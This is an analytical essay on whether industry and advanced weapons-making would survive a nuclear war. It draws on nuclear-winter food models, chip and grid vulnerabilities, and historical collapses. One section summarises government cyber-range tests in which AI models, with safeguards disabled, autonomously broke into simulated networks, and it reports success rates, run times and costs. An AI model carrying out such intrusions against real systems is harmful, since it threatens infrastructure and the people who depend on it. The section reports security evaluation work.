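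The figure of five billion deaths that Jacobsen cites comes from a 2022 study led by researchers at Rutgers University, which combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries. The study covered six scenarios, with 5 to 150 Tg of soot. The smaller ones were wars between India and Pakistan. In the largest, 4,400 warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain.

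The crop model covered maize, rice, wheat and soybeans. Average calorie production from these crops fell by 7 per cent over the first five years with 5 Tg of soot, by up to half with 47 Tg, and by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. The team assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, that countries would stop trading food, and that half of the grain normally fed to animals would go to people. It then allocated 1,911 calories a day to as many people as possible and counted everyone else as having no food.

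| Soot | Warheads on cities | Killed by the bombs | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Three billion survivors is too high an estimate for the worst case, because the study used the population of 2010 rather than today's. The countries it covered had 6.7 billion people then, and it estimated that there would be enough food for only about 1.4 billion of them. If food production has since grown in step with population, there would be enough for about 1.7 billion today. That is close to the world's population in 1900, when armies already had machine guns and factory-made artillery.

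The worst case also assumes 4,400 warheads hit cities, eleven times the 400 in the National Academies committee's American-Russian scenario. In the closest row of the table, 500 warheads leave 2.5 billion people without food. The match is rough, because the cities differ and many of the committee's warheads are more powerful. But even if Los Alamos is wrong about the smoke, an American-Russian war fought mainly against military targets might threaten half as many people with starvation as the figure Jacobsen uses.

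A newer crop study found similar losses. According to PreventionWeb, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State simulated maize under six scenarios with the same range of soot, and world production fell by 7 per cent in the mildest and 80 per cent in the most severe. ScienceBlog reports that damage to the ozone layer could let in enough ultraviolet light to reduce production by another 7 per cent, and that yields could take 7 to 12 years to recover. The study supports the Rutgers team's estimate of how a given amount of soot would affect crops, but not the amounts themselves, which both teams assumed.

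Researchers designed most crop models for gradual warming, in which farmers have decades to adapt. The National Academies committee considers them poorly suited to a sudden freeze. The models also tend to leave out shortages of fuel, fertiliser, seed and workers, any of which could reduce harvests even without a freeze.

### Trade, storage and new foods

The number of deaths would depend on how governments and households used and shared the remaining food, as well as on the weather. In the 47 Tg scenario, 2.5 billion people have no food if trade stops. The same harvests could feed everyone if people ate all the grain that now goes to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally across the world, but that level of cooperation is very unlikely just after a nuclear war.

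Ending trade would be deadly even without cooling. The Rutgers team calculated that the harvests of 2010 could have fed only 94.8 per cent of people if no food had crossed a border, leaving almost 350 million without food. That is more than the 255 million who would go without food in the 5 Tg war, because in that scenario people eat some of the grain normally fed to livestock. So in the smallest war, the loss of trade might do more harm than the cold.

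Governments facing hunger at home would have strong reasons to stop exporting food such as wheat. The National Academies committee concludes that several bad years in the main farming regions would leave less food available despite reserves, and that poor countries would suffer most. The committee draws on trade research that includes *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war* (Hochman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

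Giving animal feed to people helps most in a moderate nuclear winter. With 27 Tg of soot and no food trade, the world's food calories fall by 33 per cent if farmers keep their animals as usual, but by only 17 per cent if half of the feed goes to people. With 150 Tg, the same change reduces the loss only from 81 to 77 per cent, because the harvest fails almost completely and leaves little feed to divert.

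Stored food would buy time to plant other crops, but it couldn't replace farming for as long as the cold lasted. Suppose a country has enough food in storage to last six months. If its harvest fell by half, careful rationing could make the stores cover the gap for a year. If the harvest fell by 90 per cent, the same stores would last less than seven months.

The Rutgers estimates leave out many foods people could grow or make, such as cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouse vegetables and protein from microbes grown in tanks. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether such foods could provide balanced diets with 150 Tg of soot, and lists damage to industry, energy supplies and trade among the major uncertainties. Microbe tanks need steel, electricity and engineers. A country with working factories could therefore feed more of the people needed to run them, while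 one that had lost its factories would have to rely on what its fields could grow.

### Countries that could still feed themselves

In the Rutgers team's results, the great powers are among the countries that lose most. With 47 Tg of soot, no food trade and half the animal feed going to people, the food supply falls by roughly 80 to 90 per cent in the United States, China and Russia. In India it falls by only 18 per cent. France has 11 per cent more food, because grain it used to export or feed to animals stays available for people. These figures cover only the effects of soot and leave out bomb damage to farms, roads and ports.

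Latitude explains most of the difference. Summers in Russia and Canada are already short, so a few degrees of cooling can stop crops from ripening. Much of India is warm enough for crops to survive the same drop. But with 150 Tg, even India loses about 65 per cent of its food.

Australia does best in the largest war. Without trade, almost half of its calories would come from wheat, and in the model, wheat grows there nearly as well as usual or better. The result is less certain than it looks, because the team used spring wheat to represent all wheat and the model leaves out killing frosts. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for the best mix of hardy crops to feed New Zealanders if all trade stopped, including trade with Australia. It leaves out food already waiting for export, which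 would help for a while.

Distance from the fighting would help too. All the explosions in the National Academies scenarios are in the Northern Hemisphere, although an enemy of the United States might also attack the bases that US forces use in Australia. The Rutgers team expects large numbers of refugees to head for Australia and New Zealand. The refugees would need food but might also bring skills that small countries lack.

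### The industry that would remain

A nuclear war that damaged some countries much more than others could devastate most of the world's industry and still leave some countries able to make modern weapons. One such country would be enough to disprove the saying that the next war would be fought with sticks and stones, so the condition of the least damaged industrial countries matters more than the average damage.

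Judging by the food models, India and Australia are the clearest candidates for keeping level 4 industry. India has steelworks, arms factories and more than a billion people, though it might be fighting a nuclear war of its own. Australia makes steel, rifles and ammunition, but it imports most of its fuel and nearly all its microchips. With enough food, either might keep that industry even if it could no longer make or replace level 5 weapons.

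Factories would need more than food to stay open. The National Academies committee warns that a breakdown in one essential service, such as energy, could disable water, food, health care and communications in ways nobody can predict. It says trade links could help as well as harm. The committee couldn't quantify any of these effects, partly because economic models usually assume that markets stay close to balance. Electromagnetic pulse could add to the failures, and rebuilding lost industry might take far longer than the cold lasted.

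Some invented numbers show why the number of spared countries matters. Suppose that six industrial countries escape the bombs, and that each has a 0.3 chance of keeping its level 4 factories running. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

So there could be a good chance that at least one of the six countries would succeed, even though each would probably fail. But their chances would be linked, because the same soot would darken the sky over all six. With 150 Tg of soot, most of them might fail together. With 47 Tg, India would keep about four-fifths of its food supply, and its factories would be more likely to close for lack of fuel or parts than because their workers had starved.

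## Damage to electricity, networks and the supply of chips

In a great-power war, countries would probably lose their level 5 weapons first, because these need everything that level 4 weapons need, as well as chips and networks. For example, closing chip factories would stop production of guided missiles but not artillery shells, which would continue unless the steelworks that supply both also closed. A country is therefore at most as likely to keep its level 5 industry as its level 4 industry, and usually much less likely.

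### What drones, missiles and military AI depend on

A four-rotor drone stays in the air because a chip reads its motion sensors hundreds of times a second and adjusts each motor, which no pilot could do by hand. Missiles use chips to calculate their position and to steer. In 2022, researchers at RUSI examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components in them, mostly from American companies.

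Military AI depends on electricity and networks as well as chips. A drone can carry its own steering software, but a large language model usually runs in a data centre. The centre may use as much electricity as a city, and an officer can't reach the model if the cables or satellites fail. Starlink's satellites last about five years, so the service would slowly disappear if SpaceX stopped launching replacements, even without an attack.

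Data centres need the most advanced chips, which very few factories can make. Drones and missiles can often use older, cheaper chips made in many countries. Losing the most advanced factories would therefore limit military AI that relies on data centres long before it stopped drones from flying.

### One island and one Dutch company

Most of the best chip factories are in Taiwan. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, writes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, which are essential for AI and cutting-edge military systems.

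Taiwan's share is lower by broader measures. The German broadcaster DW puts its share of all semiconductor output in 2025 at nearly two-thirds. Focus Taiwan reports that in the second quarter of 2026 TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of sales among foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. Other governments have been encouraging companies to build factories at home. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports an older forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity would fall from 68 to 60 per cent in 2027, while the American share would rise from 12 to 17 per cent.

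ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it delivers only a few dozen a year. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that hadn't yet produced working chips. A war that spared Taiwan could therefore still halt the growth of advanced chipmaking by cutting off ASML. Machines already in use would keep running as long as their owners had spare parts and technicians.

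In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* puts the losses at 40 per cent in Taiwan, 23 per cent in South Korea, 11 per cent in China and 6.6 per cent in the United States.

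The losses Bloomberg estimates for a war over Taiwan would be terrible, but they would not amount to a collapse. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and ten years later the United States was arming itself and its allies on an enormous scale. A war over Taiwan would have to cause much wider damage than Bloomberg estimates to threaten level 4 industry.

### Electromagnetic pulse

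An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack is one way the damage could spread. The pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion has a very brief part, which can burn out small electronics, and a slower part, which drives currents through long power lines and can overheat large transformers (the machines that change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities). *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that one explosion could affect the whole mainland United States, though "affect" could mean a tripped switch or a ruined transformer.

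The only direct evidence of how the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion affects power and telephone networks comes from tests in 1962. In July, the United States exploded a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific. About 300 streetlights went out in Honolulu, some 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the city kept its power. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan later that year did more harm and disabled a long telephone line. In 1963 the two countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere and in space, so nobody has measured what such a pulse does to a grid full of microchips.

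Without tests, the estimates differ enormously. In 2017, William Graham, who had led a commission on EMP for the US Congress, and Peter Pry, who had served on its staff, testified that an attack could black out the country indefinitely and kill up to 90 per cent of Americans within a year. That year, the Electric Power Research Institute, which American power companies fund, calculated that the slow part of the pulse from one explosion would put only 3 to 14 large transformers at risk of overheating. In a fuller study in 2019, the institute predicted a blackout across several states but no nationwide failure. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other big blackouts if companies had protected their equipment against the fast part of the pulse.

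Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since power companies would have to pay for shielding and Graham and Pry had campaigned for it. The institute's figures are based on a calculation for each transformer, so they are more persuasive for a single explosion. They are less reassuring about a great-power war with several explosions, or about companies that haven't installed the protection.

The number of ruined transformers matters so much because manufacturers build most large ones to order. Moersdorf and colleagues cite a production time of 12 to 24 months, and by 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States at about two and a half years. A rough formula for the time to replace them all is

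production time + number lost ÷ number made per year

If a transformer takes 1.5 years to produce and factories can deliver 100 a year, replacing 14 would take about 1.6 years, or less if there were spares. Replacing 1,000 would take 11.5 years. People who disagree about how many transformers would burn out therefore also disagree about whether the damage would last for months or for more than a decade.

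### Missiles against power stations

The evidence about ordinary attacks on a grid is much better, because Russia has attacked Ukraine's every autumn since 2022. *The War on the Grid*, by the blogger Global Rift (2026), describes the strikes on the night of 13 October 2026. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said they significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. Two days after the strikes, the head of the national grid company advised businesses and households to get their own sources of electricity.

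Repairs can take days or months, depending on the damage. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*, reports that repairs were taking four days in November, after strikes damaged ten of the energy company DTEK's facilities in the region in one week. Only a third of Ukraine's transformers had shielding against such strikes. Many of the power stations Russia had hit would stay out of action for at least half a year, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026). DTEK's chief executive also pointed out that damage to lines and substations can cut customers off even while power stations are still generating.

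A four-day repair sounds manageable, but it may not last. Mukhina's *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (2026) describes repeat strikes that damage equipment before crews have finished mending it. If a substation works for *u* days between a repair and the next strike, and each repair takes *r* days, the share of time it works is

*u* ÷ (*u* + *r*)

If a substation takes four days to repair and runs for 16 days before the next strike, it works 80 per cent of the time. If it runs for only four days before the next strike, it works half the time. An attacker can therefore keep a city dark without destroying anything that would take years to replace, but only by continuing to attack, since most of that kind of damage stops when the strikes do.

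Ukraine has kept fighting through four winters of attacks on its power grid and into a fifth, and it still builds level 5 weapons. That is strong evidence against the idea that an army reverts to simple weapons when it loses electricity. But Ukraine can import electricity and equipment from European neighbours whose own grids are intact. In a war between great powers, a country's neighbours might be targets too.

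### AI models that break into networks

Attackers can also shut down equipment by breaking into the computers that run it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test how well AI could do this without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

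Zero Energy imitates the network of a firm that does sensitive research and, despite its name, does not involve electricity. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and did not deliberately leave a way in, so the models had to do their own security research and invent techniques. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

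*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the many caveats AISI attached to the result. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no person or AI to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A mistake in its setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

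The absence of defenders probably matters most for anyone wondering about a national grid. Suppose, with an invented number, that a security team has a 5 per cent chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour and can then lock it out. The chance that a model stays unnoticed for 15.4 hours is

0.95¹⁵·⁴ ≈ 0.45

For the slower GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours, the chance is about 0.11. Under this assumption, defenders would stop nearly nine in ten of its typical attempts and more than half of the faster model's. They would do worse against faster new models, and an attacker who can pay $168 can afford to try many times.

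A power grid belongs to many companies with different equipment. Breaking into a company's office computers doesn't give an intruder control over its switches, and engineers can often work those switches by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours, largely by driving to the substations and switching it back on.

Some of the differences favour attackers, however. Real companies have careless employees and old machines that have been forgotten, and Zero Energy had neither. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* also reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, which resembles a power station more closely, in three of ten attempts. Models are also improving worryingly fast. A model first finished AISI's simulation of a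 small, weakly defended company only in April 2026, and it succeeded in just three of ten attempts.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Cyber chief* that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The evidence from real attacks is milder so far. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none exploited a new kind of weakness and the attackers were succeeding against organisations that had neglected basic security measures.

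### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. AISI staff spent two weeks using AI to look for faults in their own research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. Software makers are doing this on a much larger scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that the developers of Linux, an operating system that much of the internet runs on, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

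Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless thinks that AI helps attackers more for now. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) gives his reasons. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and its failures do the attacker little harm. A defender's AI often gets no such signal, and it works on a live system, where blocking the wrong connection may cause the breakdown it was supposed to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each step.

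Power companies can't restart a control room every time somebody releases a patch. The British government plans to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure through a programme called Cyber Shield, but Chismon says nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough. For the next few years, engineers who can still run a grid by hand may be its best protection.

### Farming without industry

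If electricity failed everywhere for long enough, food would run short even under a clear sky. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated by how much. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and fitted a statistical model to yields of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans from around 2010. It has the form

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where the *x* terms stand for nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. Because the left side is a logarithm, each input changes the yield by a percentage, and the percentages multiply. If losing one input cut a harvest by 30 per cent and losing another cut it by 20 per cent, 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of the harvest would remain.

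The researchers then considered a loss of farm inputs. In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their tractors but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide, and they cannot irrigate with powered pumps. From the second year, they have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticide, and they use cattle to pull ploughs and supply manure.

| Crop | Loss in the first year | Loss once stocks run out |
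|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The final losses are close to what 47 teragrams of soot would cause in a nuclear winter, but the worst-hit regions are different. Africa loses about 26 per cent on average, because many of its farmers already use few industrial inputs. North America and Oceania lose nearly 48 per cent. Australia, which fares best in the soot models, is therefore in one of the worst-hit regions if industry fails. A nuclear war could cause both problems. If soot halved a harvest and the lack of industry halved it again, a quarter would remain.

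The real losses could be larger than these. Moersdorf and colleagues had to leave out improved crop varieties because they lacked data, and they think this makes their estimate too low. They also compare places that use machinery today with places that don't, where farmers own ploughs and trained animals and know how to use them. A farmer in Iowa whose tractor ran out of fuel would have none of these, so the first harvests might be much worse than they estimate. But the researchers describe their scenario as a worst case, and it requires the power to fail worldwide.

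A more recent study, *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, finds that most countries would lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports after a global loss of infrastructure. An equally severe loss of sunlight would probably disrupt trade more, because it would affect harvests less evenly.

### How long repairs would take

| What is lost | Rough time to restore it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
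| Power after a cyberattack that leaves equipment intact | Hours to weeks | Ukraine in 2015 |
| Substations and local lines after a missile strike | Days to weeks | Kyiv region in November 2026 |
| Power stations after heavy strikes | Months to more than a year | Ukrainian stations out until at least next summer |
| Large transformers without spares | One to several years | Peacetime waiting times |
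| An advanced chip factory | About four years | TSMC's first plant in Arizona, which began production in late 2024 |
| EUV lithography, if ASML and its know-how were gone | Decades | ASML's work from the late 1990s to mass production around 2019 |

These times hold only if somebody elsewhere can supply parts. If the transformer factories have no electricity either, every time in the table gets longer, and the last two might have no useful upper limit.

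Even permanently losing what the last two rows list needn't take a country below level 4. The United States fought the Second World War without microchips and with about 6 per cent of the electricity it generates today. If it lost nine-tenths of its current generation, it would still have more electricity in total than in 1945, although less per person. A government could send that power to steelworks and ammunition plants instead of data centres.

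The comparison with 1945 is a little too optimistic, because level 4 factories now contain level 5 parts. During the 2021 chip shortage, carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned because they couldn't get components that often cost only a few dollars. Some kept production going by leaving out features such as heated seats and touchscreens. An arms factory could similarly redesign its products to work without chips, but its machine tools may also contain computers. Replacing those controls with manual ones would take skilled workers and probably several years.

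How long that conversion takes matters less than whether workers are available to do it. A country that lost its chips but kept its fuel and tractors could feed its machinists while they learned older methods. If it lost its fuel and fertiliser as well, many of those machinists would have to work on farms, and the country could fall below level 4 even if most of its factories survived.

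## What past collapses did to technology and weapons

No industrial country has lost its industry for good, so the collapses historians can study happened to people who farmed or hunted and made their weapons by hand. These cases are still the best evidence on the saying's third claim, that a collapse ends the ability to make advanced arms.

The evidence on metal weapons mostly counts against the saying. Greeks forgot how to write after their palaces burned, and western Europeans lost whole industries after the Roman Empire broke up there, but both went on making good swords. Tasmania fits the saying better, because people there fought with spears, clubs and rocks, but archaeologists disagree about how much technology the Tasmanians' ancestors had lost.

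### Greece after 1200 BCE

In the thirteenth century BCE, kings in southern Greece ruled from palaces at Mycenae, Pylos and elsewhere. Their clerks kept accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B. The tablets from Pylos record how much metal the palace gave its bronzesmiths, and suggest that this small kingdom had about 400 of them. Within a few decades of 1200, fire destroyed most of the palaces. The Hittite Empire, in what is now Turkey, collapsed in the same period, and attackers burned the trading city of Ugarit on the Syrian coast. Egypt and Assyria survived but grew weaker.

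Historians still argue about the cause. Letters from the time describe famine and enemy ships, and an Egyptian pharaoh boasted of beating invaders who came by sea. Pollen and sediments suggest a long drought, and earthquakes damaged several cities. In *1177 B.C.* (2014), the archaeologist Eric Cline argues that the states could have survived any one of these troubles but not several at once, because they relied on one another for goods such as metal and grain. War was certainly part of the collapse, but some of the invaders may have been fleeing hunger, so the fighting could have been as much a result as a cause.

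The Greeks lost writing. Only palace clerks had used Linear B, almost entirely for accounts, and once there were no stores to count, nobody had a reason to learn it. Greeks began to write again about 400 years later, in the eighth century BCE, with an alphabet borrowed from the Phoenicians. They also stopped building palaces and painting frescoes, but they kept farming, making pottery on the wheel and working bronze.

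What happened to a weapon depended largely on who had supplied the resources for it. The palaces had kept war chariots, which need trained horses, wheelwrights and spare parts, and the chariot forces disappeared with the palaces. Archaeologists also find very little bronze body armour from the next four centuries. But Greek smiths kept making a new type of sword, strong enough to cut as well as stab, that was spreading through the region around 1200 BCE. By about 1000 BCE they were making it from iron.

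In that respect, weapons improved after the collapse. One explanation is that smiths turned to iron, whose ore is common, because the breakdown of long-distance trade cut off the tin they needed for bronze. The shortage can't have been complete, since Greeks never stopped using bronze. Lead pollution helps researchers trace Roman mining but is little use for this period. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* points out that smelting copper may release little lead, and that people sometimes melted down old metal instead of smelting more. Whatever the reason, iron suited a poorer world, because a village could arm itself without a king to import the metal. Greece was at level 2 of the weapon scale before the collapse and stayed there.

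### The western Roman Empire

The western half of the Roman Empire lost one province after another during the fifth century CE, and its last emperor in Italy fell in 476. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The End of The Roman Empire*, thinks archaeology shows an abrupt end, contrary to a newer view among scholars that Roman culture was quietly "transformed" and the barbarians settled in peacefully. In *A Return to Prehistory?*, an extract from his book on the subject, Ward-Perkins (2005) argues that the economy not only shrank but lost entire industries and trading networks.

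Much of Ward-Perkins's evidence is pottery, which survives in the ground when most other goods have rotted or rusted. Roman potters made huge quantities of consistently high-quality pots. Traders carried them for hundreds of kilometres, and poor people could afford them. He thinks this combination did not return to the former Roman lands until perhaps the fourteenth century, some 800 years later. BookPage's review of the book also mentions that tiled roofs disappeared and that people almost stopped using coins in daily life.

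Britain lost the most. Ward-Perkins writes that some basic skills vanished there entirely. British potters stopped using the wheel in the fifth century, and it didn't return for about 300 years. Builders stopped working in mortared stone and brick until missionaries brought masons from the Continent after 597. Ward-Perkins blames specialisation. Most people had bought their pots from distant workshops, so when the workshops closed, few knew how to make a decent pot. The University of Oxford's summary of his book, *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, describes a return to living standards typical of prehistoric times.

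Roman smelting left a record in Greenland's ice. The Romans got most of their silver from lead ores, and smelting them released lead into the air, some of which fell there with the snow. Joseph McConnell and colleagues (2018) measured the lead in ice from between 1100 BCE and 800 CE. Emissions were highest in the first two centuries CE. They fell sharply during two great plagues, the first of which began in 165, and stayed low for more than 500 years. Peat bogs show a similar decline. In *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, an index of lead emissions falls from about 63 to about 42 in the early Middle Ages, its lowest value since the end of the Stone Age, then climbs to about 130 in the late Middle Ages. Researchers attribute the early medieval fall to plague, a colder climate and political weakness, but dispute how much each contributed.

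The lead record is a poor guide to weapons, though. The big drop in lead came about three centuries before the last western emperor fell, and Roman armies remained formidable for most of that time. Lead levels track silver mining, and hence money, better than they track iron production. A shortage of money can still leave an army short of weapons, but more slowly than a shortage of iron would.

Roman soldiers of the fourth century got their equipment from state factories. An official register from around 400 lists about 35, roughly 20 of them in the west. They specialised. Concordia in northern Italy made arrows, Pavia made bows and Lucca made swords. Taxes paid for the factories, and as the western government lost its tax-paying provinces, it lost the factories too. The eastern empire kept its own, and in 539 the emperor Justinian was still trying to stop private workshops from competing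 with them.

Smiths in the west went on making excellent swords without the factories. In the 520s Theodoric, the Gothic king of Italy, thanked a northern ruler for a gift of blades that could cut through armour and had a rippling pattern down the middle. Smiths make this pattern by twisting rods of iron and steel together and hammering them into one piece, which takes great skill. The lord buried at Sutton Hoo in eastern England in the early seventh century had a sword of this kind, at a time when English potters still worked without a wheel.

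Fewer soldiers had good equipment after the Roman state collapsed in the west. A Frankish law code from the seventh century values a mail shirt at 12 gold coins, a sword with its scabbard at 7, and a healthy ox at 2. Only rich men could own a mail shirt at the price of six oxen, whereas the Roman state had supplied armour to ordinary soldiers by the thousand. A spear and shield together cost about as much as one ox. Large catapults powered by twisted sinew also became rare in the west, though the eastern army still used them to defend the city of Rome in 537.

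The Franks, Lombards and Saxons fought organised wars throughout these centuries even though the factories had closed, so the saying's fourth claim holds in this case. But they fought at level 2, as the Romans had.

### Why the factories closed and the smithies stayed open

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter offers a general explanation for collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials, specialists and regulations. The first additions bring large benefits and use few resources, but later ones use more and achieve less, until a society needs nearly all its spare resources to maintain itself. When a shock comes, people have little reason to keep supporting the system, and it collapses.

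If Tainter is right, a collapse should first destroy whatever only a central government could pay for. The history of weapons in Greece and Rome fits this well. Taxes paid for Greek chariot forces and Roman arms factories, but village smiths made their living selling knives and ploughshares to their neighbours and could make spearheads with the same tools.

Critics reply that nobody has measured these falling returns, so it is hard to tell whether they caused a collapse or whether Tainter has only described it in other words. Constantinople's government was at least as complex as the western one, yet it lasted almost a thousand years longer. Tainter also thought that many Romans were better off without the empire. The evidence is mixed. Kemp points out that people in the west grew taller, but they also had worse pots and roofs.

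Tainter also argues that a state with strong rivals can't simply give up its burdensome organisation, because a neighbour would take it over. He therefore expected modern states to survive or collapse together. The same rivalry may explain why people kept making swords after they stopped making roof tiles, since a Frankish king could live under thatch but would probably have been killed by his rivals if his smiths had forgotten how to make swords.

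### Tasmania and the number of people who know a skill

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, perhaps 4,000 people lived there and used about two dozen kinds of tool. The men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland, 200 kilometres north across the strait, had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs and spear-throwers.

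The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians had lost much of their technology because too few of them were left to learn from one another. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there was one for every fifteen, and by 3,500 years ago there were none. Fish bones also disappeared from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. Henrich thinks the islanders probably also lost warm clothing, nets and barbed spears, though he allows that they may never have had some of the things he lists.

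His explanation is a mathematical model:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The symbols mean the following:

- *z* is the average level of some skill, such as making bone points, and Δz is how much it changes from one generation to the next.
- α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person he or she copies. It is large for skills that are hard to pick up.
- β is how much learners differ from one another in what they end up doing.
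- N is the number of people who learn the skill and can learn it from one another.
- ε is a mathematical constant, about 0.577, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Henrich assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person in the group. He also assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. In such a group, the best of N people will on average be better than the group's average by

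β ln N

Learners then lose some of that advantage. Most fall short by about α, but a few lucky or inventive ones do much better, which raises the average by βε. The average copy is therefore worse than the original by α − βε. Subtracting this loss from the advantage of copying the best person gives the model:

Δz = β ln N − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The skill holds steady when Δz is zero. Solving for N gives the critical population:

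N* = exp(α/β − ε)

A group smaller than N* gets worse at the skill with each generation, and a larger one gets better. N* is about 620 people when α/β, the measure of the skill's difficulty, is 7, and about 12,400 when it is 10. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies N* by about 2.7.

In the model, a group can lose one skill while improving at another. If β is 1 and the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, Δz for a skill with an α of 7 falls from 1.87 to 0.48, so people still improve, but more slowly. For a skill with an α of 8, Δz falls from 0.87 to −0.52, and the skill starts to decay. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill, excluding children and the sex that didn't practise it. He notes that the islanders' stone tools became somewhat finer during the millennia when their bone tools vanished.

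Henrich also describes losses in the Pacific. The people of the Torres Islands must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century they had only bamboo rafts too flimsy to leave the island group. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands had also lost the skill of building seaworthy canoes, and by the mid-nineteenth century some were slowly relearning it.

### Did the Tasmanians really lose anything?

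Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, replied that the islanders' tools were good enough for what they needed. He thinks people are more likely to drop a skill because they have changed how they get food than because they have run out of experts. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, add that nearly all the bone points come from very cold periods, when people probably used them to make clothes. As the climate warmed, people needed fewer clothes and so fewer points. Giving up fish may also have made sense, because the islanders already ate more protein than they needed and were short of carbohydrates, and fish would have added more protein.

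Henrich had already answered the point about climate by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, a similar but colder place at the tip of South America. The people there had bows, nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took fourteen steps to make. Unlike the Tasmanians, they were also in contact with larger groups to the north. This is good evidence that a cold, wet coast doesn't by itself make such tools useless.

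But Andersson and Read's own comparison is harder for Henrich to explain. About 400 Inuit in eastern Greenland, living far from other groups, made a harpoon with 36 parts. If a thousand Tasmanian learners were too few to maintain a simple bone point, 400 people should not have been able to make that harpoon. According to Andersson and Read, Henrich now accepts that the demands of the Arctic explain the complexity of Inuit tools.

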